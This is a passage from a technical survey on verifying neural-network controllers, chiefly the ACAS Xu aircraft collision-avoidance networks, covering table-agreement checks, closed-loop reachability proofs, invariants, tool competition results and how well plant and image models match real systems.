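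3. A verifier tries to prove that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
4. If it finds no proof, the engineers store the box together with its table entries.
5. In flight, a check module looks up the current situation. If it lies in a stored box, the table entries supply the advisory, and otherwise the network does.

The verified property for a box B is

advisories of the network on B ⊆ advisories of the table on B

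Timeouts are much less of a problem in this arrangement than elsewhere. If the verifier cannot settle a box, that box is stored with the boxes known to contain disagreements, so an undecided query uses more memory but does not reduce safety.

The study divided the space into 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, an incomplete abstract method, processed them in about 15 minutes per network design. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. DeepPoly did well where the advisories' scores were far apart. The exact solvers were needed where ACAS Xu orders avoidance turns, so the proofs that took longest were also the most relevant to safety.

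*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement between network and table in that study was 95.4 percent for one design and 95.8 percent for another. These averages make the networks look somewhat better than they are. Beyond 10,000 feet the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" 95 percent of the time, so a network that never ordered a turn would do about as well there. Below 5,000 feet the table gives that advisory only 15 percent of the time, and Damour and colleagues found that agreement falls as the distance shrinks. The stored boxes correct the disagreements that the verifier detects, and they took up about a tenth as much memory as the networks.

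These results cover only a narrow slice of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and set τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, to zero. They justify the speeds by observing that decisions are mostly similar when an aircraft flies more slowly, but this observation is not a proof and does not cover faster aircraft. They calculate that letting the speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. If each box took as long as before, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months per design. They would probably need longer, because each box would have two more dimensions.

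### What agreement on a box means

For 87 percent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner. In these boxes, a proof that the network gives this advisory throughout also shows that it matches the original system between the corners. Christensen and colleagues explain that the table-based logic interpolates the scores there. An advisory with the lowest score at every corner also has the lowest weighted average, so interpolation cannot change the choice.

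Boxes with mixed corners are less clear. Suppose that the scores at two neighbouring points are:

| | Weak left | Weak right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second point | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway (interpolated) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

"Weak left" has the lowest score at the first point, "weak right" at the second, and "clear of conflict" halfway between them. If the other corners of the box add no new advisory, the property allows the network to output only "weak left" or "weak right" anywhere inside. A network that reproduced the interpolated table perfectly would therefore fail the check at the halfway point. The check could still pass a network that output "weak right" very close to the first point, although "weak left" has a much lower score there in the table.

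The property is therefore a reasonable definition of agreement but not the only one, and in mixed boxes it is weaker than exact agreement. An engineer who needed a stronger guarantee could store every mixed box, but this would mean keeping about 13 percent of the boxes in memory.

### The assurance case for the hybrid controller

Damour and colleagues built an assurance case of 120 elements around this design. Three of its parts show how the proofs fit in:

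| Part | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The requirements for each part of the controller capture the intended behaviour | The table's decisions are the reference, so the network and the stored entries must match them and the switch must choose correctly |
| Robustness | Engineers have identified and mitigated the situations in which the network is not robust | The box check identifies them, and the stored entries mitigate them |
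| Validation | The complete controller behaves acceptably in operation | Simulations compare it with the original table-based design in many encounters |

The validation part of the case uses simulations to address a defeater, a stated reason why a conclusion might be false. The defeater is that standardised data alone may not be enough to demonstrate conformity, so a network that matches an accepted table may still need further validation.

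*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops the argument into reusable patterns and applies them to ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, the case uses Goal Structuring Notation and links each piece of evidence, including formal verification and performance measurements, to an objective in a planned aviation standard for machine learning. Its central reasoning is that the table is the formal specification, so agreement with the table over every box amounts to exhaustive verification against the requirements, and the stored entries correct any remaining disagreement. Gabreau and colleagues caution that they worked from an unfinished draft of the standard and that the interpretation is their own.

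This argument is much tighter than the one for "directly ahead and closing", because the verified property is almost the same statement as the component's requirement and, within the fixed speeds, no input falls outside the boxes. It still rests on assumptions, notably that the verifier is sound and that the check module works correctly. If an unsound verifier reports a false proof for a box, the controller will use the network there with no table entry to correct it. A fault in the check module could also send a situation to the network when its box is in storage. Engineers can verify the check module with conventional methods, since it contains nothing learned.

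### Checking points instead of boxes

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center check networks without a verifier. They run the networks for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance, at every point of their tables. Wherever a network's advisory differs from the table's, they store the table's advisory as the correct one.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
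|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The networks trained on the same points that the check covers. In most machine learning this would invalidate the result, but here the aim is to compress a finite table, so the developers want the networks to memorise it. The percentages imply about 7,500 stored points for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS. With these points stored, the combined system matches the table at every grid point however poor the networks are, although worse networks need more memory.

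Such a check is exhaustive testing, and it is quick. Christensen and colleagues measured 46 microseconds per input for VCAS on an ordinary processor, so checking all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour. However, the result covers only those points, not the inputs between them. A network that outputs a turn advisory for intruders at 5,000 and 6,000 feet can still output "clear of conflict" at 5,500, because the slope of a ReLU network's output can change anywhere between tested points. A proof over the box from 5,000 to 6,000 feet would rule that out.

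The controller closes this gap by rounding each situation to the nearest grid point before it consults the stored entries or the network. If N is the network with its stored corrections, T the table and r the rounding function, the sweep shows that N(p) = T(p) for every grid point p, and therefore

N(r(x)) = T(r(x)) for every situation x in the covered range

The network never receives an input of 5,500 feet, so its behaviour there no longer matters. Cofer lists this technique as an option for simple systems because it can limit or remove the need to consider how a network behaves between its training points.

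The guarantee holds in flight only if every input passes through the rounding step and the result exactly matches a number that the sweep tested. A difference in the last digit could make the controller miss a stored correction. The safety argument must also show that T(r(x)), the right advisory for the rounded situation, is acceptable for the real one, because the sweep cannot show this.

HCAS has 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the angle by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, this moves its assumed position sideways by up to about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. The time values include 40 and 60 seconds with nothing between, so rounding can also misstate the remaining time by 10 seconds. Near the midpoint between two grid values, a little sensor noise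 may switch the controller back and forth between two advisories. The original system interpolates instead of rounding, so evidence about it does not automatically apply to the rounded system, though these differences do not show that the rounded system is unsafe.

The other open question is how much storage the full system would need. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. If 0.35 percent of those points still needed storage, and each entry took 21 bytes for five inputs and an advisory, the entries would take about 88 megabytes per network and 3.5 gigabytes for 40 networks. That is nearly as much as the 4-gibibyte table the networks are supposed to replace. Better networks or more efficient storage might avoid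 this, and Christensen and colleagues present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified product.

### Whether the table is safe

A new controller that agrees perfectly with the old one also has its faults. The table did not prevent every near mid-air collision in the simulations by Julian and colleagues, and an exact copy would do no better. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* notes that the original policy considers only one intruder, so a hybrid controller that matches it everywhere would handle a second aircraft no better.

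Confidence in the reference has to come from other sources, mainly simulation and the standardisation process. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, on the related system for airliners, describes simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. This evidence is extensive, but it concerns ACAS Xa, and its value depends on how well the simulated encounters represent real ones. Agreement with the reference is also an open-loop property, so it does not show that a sequence of advisories that all match the table will keep two aircraft apart.

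## Closed-loop reachability results

Showing that a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart requires following the aircraft and the network together from one advisory to the next. Closed-loop reachability analysis does this for a set of starting states at once.

### One control step at a time

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every state in which the system can begin.
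2. Use a verifier to bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in the set.
3. Use the plant model to compute a set that contains every state the system can enter under those commands before the next command is due.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Go back to step 2 with the states that are possible when the next command is due.

Suppose that a car is 20 to 22 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s when a network starts to brake. A verifier has proved that the network's braking always lies between 4 and 5 m/s². If the network gives a new command every half second, the steps produce these ranges:

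| Time | Speed | Distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 20 to 22 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 to 8 m/s | 15.5 to 17.6 m |
| 1 s | 5 to 6 m/s | 12 to 14.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 to 4 m/s | 9.5 to 12.6 m |
| 2 s | 0 to 2 m/s | 8 to 12 m |
| 2.5 s | 0 m/s | 7.5 to 12 m |

The last row agrees with the formula for stopping distance, v²/(2a). At the weakest braking, the car needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop, so a car that starts 20 metres away stops with at least 7.5 metres to spare. This assumes a dry road and a correct distance reading.

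The verifier has to prove the braking range for every distance and speed in the table. A proof that covered only the first row would also hold for a network that releases the brake 9 metres from the obstacle.

### How the error grows

Each step over-approximates the set of reachable states, and the next step starts from that enlarged set. An overlap with the unsafe states is therefore inconclusive, because the system may be unable to enter any of the overlapping states.

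One source of error is that the analysis loses the connection between a state and the command it produces. For example, the network might brake at 5 m/s² throughout when the car starts 20 metres away and at 4 m/s² throughout when it starts 22 metres away, with the braking rate changing linearly in between. The car would then always stop at least 9.5 metres from the obstacle, but the table gives 7.5 metres because it combines the shortest starting distance with the weakest braking.

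Rotation causes another error, which compounds. Suppose an analysis stores an intruder's possible positions as a square, in axes that turn with the ownship. During a strong turn, the square rotates 3 degrees each second, and each time the analysis has to enclose it in a new upright square about 5 percent wider. After a minute, the stored square is about 20 times as wide as the true one.

Engineers can reduce these errors by storing more complicated shapes or by splitting the starting set into small pieces. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) split the starting set for ACAS Xu in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They could not prove the system safe with all the starting states in one box. They then used 198,764 boxes, halved and retried any that failed, and proved safety for 90.3 percent of the starting set. The other 9.7 percent is undecided and includes many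 encounters with an intruder approaching from the left, which were among the most critical.

### Bounded time and invariants

The braking analysis can end after 2.5 seconds because the car has stopped by then, but most systems keep running. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, has to be safe however long the trip lasts, so a proof that covers only the first five seconds is not enough.

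A proof for all time needs an invariant, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave. It must meet three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in it, the system stays in it.

For the braking car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the braking. The margin left after braking to a stop at 4 m/s² is

m = d − v²/8

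While the car is moving, the margin changes at the rate

−v + va/4 = v(a/4 − 1)

This is never negative if a is at least 4, so the margin cannot shrink. It starts at 7.5 metres or more, so the states with m ≥ 7.5 form an invariant. This gives the same 7.5 metres without time steps over which error could build up. The only fact it requires about the network is that a ≥ 4 in those states, for speeds and distances up to their starting values.

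### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent near mid-air collisions over their whole operating range. They chose assumptions that favour safety:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- Turns are ideal and the ownship's speed is constant.
- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.

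They also added quantisation to the controller, rounding to a grid as in the point-by-point checks of HCAS and VCAS. A single run of the network then gives its output for a whole grid cell. The method needs no neural network verifier and works for a network of any size, provided it has few inputs.

The search begins with the near mid-air collisions. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, the algorithm does the following:

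1. It computes exactly which states could have led there one second earlier under a given advisory.
2. It runs the network on the grid cells that contain those states and discards the cells where the network would have given a different advisory.
3. It repeats the calculation from the remaining states.
4. It stops when no states remain, or when it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter can begin.

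If no search reaches such a starting state, the quantised system is safe. If one does, the researchers replay that encounter with the original networks and without rounding. If the original system avoids the near mid-air collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

The first attempt usually found a near mid-air collision in the original system within a minute. They describe four encounters in detail:

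| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft pass within 309 ft |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The network turns the ownship back into the path of an intruder behind it |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The network keeps ordering a right turn until the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the end of a 159-second encounter |

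The third case is only just inside the 500-foot limit. In the fourth, the advisory flips when the angle to the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its value jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect this jump is the cause.

The second case is the most worrying because the network creates the danger. On their original straight courses, the two aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. Evaluators often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions in simulation with and without it. A network can do well on that measure and still cause near mid-air collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

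The first case shows why open-loop properties are not enough. From the moment the intruder comes into range, the network commands a turn 56 times in a row. The property "the network commands a turn" therefore holds at every step, yet the aircraft nearly collide. Most of these are weak right turns. In the same idealised model, a strong right turn held from the start would have kept the ownship about 2,500 feet or more from the intruder's path. Bak and Tran instead suggest retraining the networks with a longer range so that the turn can begin earlier.

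They next looked for operating conditions that they could prove safe. The proof for the quantised system succeeded with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed in its range. It took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and covered 3.7 million cases. They found the third encounter in the table when they set the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof covers only aircraft flying at roughly the speed of sound, which excludes most unmanned aircraft.

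The counterexamples apply to the original networks, but the proof does not, since the original system may behave differently between grid points. An engineer who wants to use the proof has to put the rounding step into the aircraft. The proof checks for near mid-air collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they can enter and leave it between checks. For many such encounters, a check would catch a nearly identical one that starts a fraction of a second earlier or later, but the proof does not guarantee this for all of them. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

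For comparison, the researchers ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near mid-air collisions. With changing altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. None of the near mid-air collisions in the same-altitude simulations had the ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. These counts are weak evidence of how often near mid-air collisions happen in service, because the simulations sampled speeds and angles evenly instead of following real traffic.

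### Proofs for simpler collision avoidance networks

Earlier work had more success with easier systems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, the open-source systems that Christensen and colleagues later checked point by point. They divided the state space into cells and used a verifier to find every advisory that each network could give in each cell. They then followed the cells forwards, one second at a time:

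| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Proved separation | 390 ft vertically | 1,046 ft horizontally |

Separation was proved only for the most tightly constrained aircraft motion. In both systems, the set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing from one step to the next. Every later step then produces the same set, so the final set is an invariant and the result holds for all time.

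The proofs depend heavily on how closely pilots and aircraft follow the assumed behavior. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer let the ownship's acceleration vary from its nominal value by increasing amounts. At 5 ft/s² in either direction, the proved separation when the aircraft meet was 101 feet, just over the required 100. At 6 ft/s², it fell to 12 feet and the proof failed. The HorizontalCAS proof failed with a slight variation in turn rate until they retrained the networks to give alerts more readily. The new networks tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second but would also interrupt more flights.

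Pilot delay exposed a fault in the controller's logic. If the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, the ownship might climb past the intruder's altitude while following an old advisory. The network would then reverse its advice, the pilot might respond late again, and the cycle could repeat. The proof succeeded after the researchers added a rule against reversing twice. For HorizontalCAS with position errors of up to 5 percent, they found no proof, and the verifier took about a hundred times as long.

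HorizontalCAS also fixes the speeds at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. When the researchers made the speeds equal, the proof failed, partly because the over-approximation included positions closer to the ownship than the intruder could really reach. Bak and Tran later analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the quantised version safe in about a minute. On 128 virtual processors, that is at most about two hours of processor time, so quantisation saves a great deal of computation.

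### Turning an invariant into a query about the network

An open-loop property can support a closed-loop guarantee if it is derived from an invariant. In the braking example, "the network brakes at 4 m/s² or more in these states" is an ordinary output bound, but it implies safety for all time because the margin calculation already accounts for the car's motion.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, apply this idea to harder systems. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about programs that control continuous motion. An engineer first uses it to prove that a control envelope, a rule listing the permitted actions in each state, keeps the system inside an invariant. The envelope for a car might allow any acceleration that still leaves room to stop after the next control period. The method then generates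 one query about the network:

if x is in the invariant, then f(x) is an action that the envelope permits in x

If a sound verifier proves this for every x, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, for unlimited time. The query usually contains products and squares, such as v² in the braking margin, which ordinary verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that covers these curves with straight-line approximations, passes the pieces to an existing verifier and rechecks any apparent counterexample against the original formula. In their collision avoidance study, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but their method needed about 19,000.

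One study analysed eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each used after a different previous advisory, against an intruder in level flight. The networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one encounter, the network reverses a climb into a descent and causes a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two safe results have a large exception, because the analysis ignores the advisory "clear of conflict". A less thorough search with climbing and descending intruders also found counterexamples for both of these networks.

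These failures do not contradict the VerticalCAS proof. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller networks and started their analysis 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, or with the intruder at the edge of the altitude range. Teuber and colleagues started from every state in the invariant, including states only six seconds before the aircraft meet. Some of these states may never arise if the controller has been active from the beginning of the encounter. The stricter test is useful if an intruder can appear late, or if a pilot can switch the system on during an encounter.

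Another network, trained to steer an airship in wind, performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts would cause it to fail.

### Learned safety certificates

For a braking car, an engineer can write down the margin m by hand. For a complicated system nobody may know a suitable formula, so some researchers train a second network to supply one. This network, h, is a neural safety certificate (many papers call it a neural barrier certificate). If p(x, u) is the state that follows x after command u, a verifier has to prove three statements:

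- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- h(p(x, f(x))) ≥ 0 for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0.

These are the three conditions for an invariant, where h(x) ≥ 0 marks the states inside it. The safety argument doesn't need to justify how h was trained, because a badly trained h fails the check. The third condition must hold everywhere in the invariant, so testing it on samples is not enough. In this form, the guarantee applies only at control steps, and a continuous-time version needs a condition on the rate of change of h.

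The checking has been the bottleneck. In early 2024, Teuber and colleagues reported that related methods for verifying systems over unlimited time had not handled networks larger than about 30 units in similar settings. Their own approach, which used an invariant from the control literature, handled a network with 270 ReLUs.

Engineers can also enforce the certificate at runtime. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety argument for a military aircraft with a filter between the network and the controls. The filter changes any command that would violate a barrier function, which plays the same role as h. Engineers then prove that the filter is correct and don't have to verify the network's behaviour in every state. They still have to show that the filter can always find a safe command in time.

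### What the tools can do in 2026

An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, gives the clearest picture of current closed-loop tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and twelve problems. The networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and no more than 12 inputs. The fastest complete proofs for a selection of the problems, with the network running at fixed intervals, were:

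| Problem | Time covered | Network runs every | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 5 s | 0.1 s | 33 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 1 s | 0.05 s | 67 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 0.2 s | 135 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 0.2 s | 2.3 s |
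| Pole balancing on a cart | 10 s | 0.02 s | None |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 1 s | None |

The cruise control result shows how short these horizons are. The car in front brakes at about 2 m/s² from 32 m/s, so it would take roughly 16 seconds to stop, but the proof covers only the first five, when both cars are still moving.

The starting sets are often small too. One tool, CORA, solved the pole-balancing problem only after shrinking the starting range of each of four variables to 40 percent, which left under 3 percent of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach found a proof only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower than required. CROWN-Reach covered the full set by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, but took 58 minutes.

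In the docking problem, CORA's simulations look stable, but its computed reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, a nonlinear formula relating the permitted speed to the distance. In pole balancing, the network runs 500 times in ten seconds, and each run can add error.

The training method can greatly affect verification time. CORA took 412 seconds on the robot's standard network and 2.3 seconds on a network trained on sets of states instead of single points. Between 2025 and 2026 JuliaReach became much faster on several problems, but the other three tools took about as long as before, and the list of solved problems hardly changed.

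One disagreement between tools comes from timing. Three tools proved that a network controlling a single pendulum meets its requirement when it runs every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously and found a violation. If a network runs at fixed intervals, the analysis should use those intervals. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies continuous control for a taxiing aircraft and calls it the most accurate possible model.

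### What a citation has to state

"The closed loop is verified" is too vague to use in a safety argument. A reader has to know which controller the result covers, where the system starts, how long the guarantee lasts, how often the network runs and the analysis checks for danger, what disturbances it allows and what counts as unsafe. For two of the collision avoidance proofs, these details are:

| | Bak and Tran, fast ownship | Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS |
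|---|---|---|
| Controller | ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs | 40 smaller networks |
| Initial set | More than 60,760 ft apart; ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s | Any position 80 s before loss of vertical separation, or the edge of sensor range later; speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s |
| Time horizon | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Time between commands and between checks | 1 s for both | 1 s for both |
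| Disturbance bounds | No sensor error, delay or variation in turns; intruder flies straight | The same for the original networks; turn rates may vary by 0.2°/s for the retrained ones |
| Unsafe set | Less than 500 ft apart horizontally, without vertical separation | The same |

Disturbance bounds need their own evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues ask for a table of limits supported by standards, literature and expert review, and for documented control rates and delays.

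Another part of the system has to ensure that encounters begin inside the initial set. Neither initial set in the table contains an encounter in which a sensor first detects an intruder 30,000 feet away at the same altitude. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore tested how late an intruder could appear. With HorizontalCAS at its fixed speeds, they proved safety for any intruder that first appears outside a circle of radius 6,800 feet, centred 4,800 feet ahead of the ownship. This means the sensors must detect an intruder straight ahead when it is at least 11,600 feet away.

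## Whether the verified model matches the physical system

The braking analysis assumed a dry road, on which a car that starts 20 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s stops with at least 7.5 metres to spare. Suppose that on a wet road the car achieves only 60 percent of the deceleration in the model. The weakest braking drops from 4 to 2.4 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes

10² / (2 × 2.4) ≈ 20.8 metres

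A car that starts 20 metres away can now hit the obstacle, at about 2 m/s. The proof is still correct for the modelled car, which has better grip.

On the wet road, the network also operates outside the conditions the verifier checked. The dry car never gets closer than 7.5 metres, so the step-by-step analysis did not need a proof about braking below that distance. The wet car gets closer while still moving, and the proof does not rule out the network releasing the brake there. Fetzer's objection to proofs about physical machines is strongest here.

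### Evidence for a plant model

Engineers can allow for modelling error by adding a bounded disturbance to the plant model. In the braking example, they could multiply the commanded deceleration by a factor k that can change at any moment to any value from 0.6 to 1. The analysis then correctly fails to prove the car safe if it starts 20 metres away. It succeeds if the car begins to brake at 21 metres, or if it approaches at 9 m/s, which reduces the longest stopping distance to 16.9 metres.

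The new proof covers every k in the range, so the claim becomes "no collision, provided that k is at least 0.6". It still has no probability attached, but 0.6 is an estimate, and k would fall below it on ice. In their military aircraft argument, Rowanhill and colleagues ask for the vehicle equations to be checked by analysis, review and a higher-fidelity simulation, whose validity also needs checking.

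In conformance testing, engineers drive the real car and check that every recorded state lies inside the reachable set that the model gives for that moment. In the dry-road model, the speed after one second lies between 5 and 6 m/s. On a wet road, a car with 60 percent of the deceleration would still be moving at 7 m/s or more, so a single wet run would expose the error, but dry runs would all pass even if the engineers made a thousand of them.

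If every recorded run of the physical system stays inside the model's reachable set, this proves only that the model covers those runs. When a run falls outside the set, engineers can widen the model's disturbance range until the set contains the run, but they then need new recordings to test the widened model. If they widen the range too far, the model will pass every test but be too loose to prove anything useful.

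A statistical bound turns recordings into a statement about the next run. One method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Record n runs under the conditions of intended use.
2. Give each run one score, such as the largest difference between the model and the car at any moment.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it q.
4. The next run under the same conditions then has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − δ.

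With 99 runs and δ = 0.01, q is the largest of the 99 scores. If a closed-loop proof tolerates model errors up to q, the next run is safe with probability at least 99 percent. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the next run must come from the same mix of conditions as the recordings, so a figure from a dry region does not carry over to a rainy one.

That 99 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded, so the coverage from their own set may be lower. To be 95 percent confident that the largest score covers at least 99 percent of future runs, they need 299 runs, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests. Either way, the number of recorded runs limits the final claim, even though the proof may hold for unlimited time. Reducing δ to one in a million takes about a million runs.

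### Generated images in place of a camera

A plant model can start from the laws of motion, but no equation gives the camera image from the aircraft's position alone, because the image also depends on the sun, the weather and the tyre marks on the runway. A closed-loop analysis needs the set of all the images possible at each position, or a substitute for it.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a system that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s using a camera on the wing. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator to produce the camera's pictures. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from the originals. The generator's inputs here are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error,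 and two latent numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a combined network that takes four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which makes it small enough for existing verification tools. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. For an aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stayed there.

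Katz and colleagues simplified the problem considerably to make verification possible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, while the verified system uses 8 × 16 greyscale images. They also replaced the original generator with a smaller network. When the generator produced odd artefacts near the ends of its latent range, they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36 percent of the latent square.

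The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make for the same aircraft state. These distances are useful for comparing generators, and they exposed one that had failed to learn parts of the centreline. But all the training images come from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, so the distances don't measure what the generator leaves out in fog or at another airport.

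Later researchers disagree about the latent numbers, and Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that engineers have to choose wide ranges for these numbers because they have no physical meaning, so the verifier covers far more images than the camera would ever take. Their generator makes exactly one image per state, and they train it so that the controller reacts to the generated image as it does to the original. The computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the model contains no variation in lighting or weather.

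Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latent numbers but tie each one to a physical quantity, so that a range of values corresponds to a range of real conditions. They also developed a stronger verification procedure and tested it on emergency braking in a driving simulator. The starting states, from 0 to 60 metres and 0 to 30 m/s, form 10,000 cells:

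| | Earlier method, grey GAN | New method, grey GAN | New method, colour model with physical latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Counterexample found | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| Similarity to unseen camera images (1 = identical) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.823 |

The new procedure resolves every cell of a benchmark on which the earlier method left 38 percent unresolved. However, this complete result is for the GAN, whose images resemble the camera's much less. The researchers had not yet analysed most of the unresolved cells in the last column. For that column, they also replaced the benchmark's original perception network with one that is easier to verify but has more than twice the average distance error. They state that no formal guarantee connects their generated images to the camera. The camera in these experiments is itself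 simulated.

The plant model contains no disturbance, so full braking always gives 7.93 m/s². By the model's equations, in about 32 percent of the starting states the vehicle is too fast and too close for any controller to stop it in time, which probably explains most of the counterexamples. If a wet road cut the deceleration to 60 percent, that share would rise to about 47 percent, leaving at most 53 percent that could be safe. The grey result includes safety proofs for 65 percent. On such a road, at least 12 percent of the starting states would therefore certainly end in a collision despite a correct proof of safety, however good the generated images are.

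### Error rates in place of images

Another approach models only the network's errors and leaves out the images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its errors. When the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct 67.5 percent of the time, to one side 30.4 percent of the time, and to the other side 2.1 percent of the time.

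These frequencies replace both the camera and the network. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with random steps, combines the frequencies with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. It calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The size of the network no longer matters, so the method suits perception networks that no verifier can handle. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the result, but that calculation did not get beyond four steps within two hours.

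The method assumes that the test images are independent samples from the distribution of images the camera will see in use, and that this distribution does not change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much the second assumption matters. They split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network gets the heading right in 91.25 percent of bright images and 53.87 percent of dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts straight and centred, the worst-case probability of a failure over 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which overstates the probability for a day flight about tenfold and understates it for a night flight by almost half.

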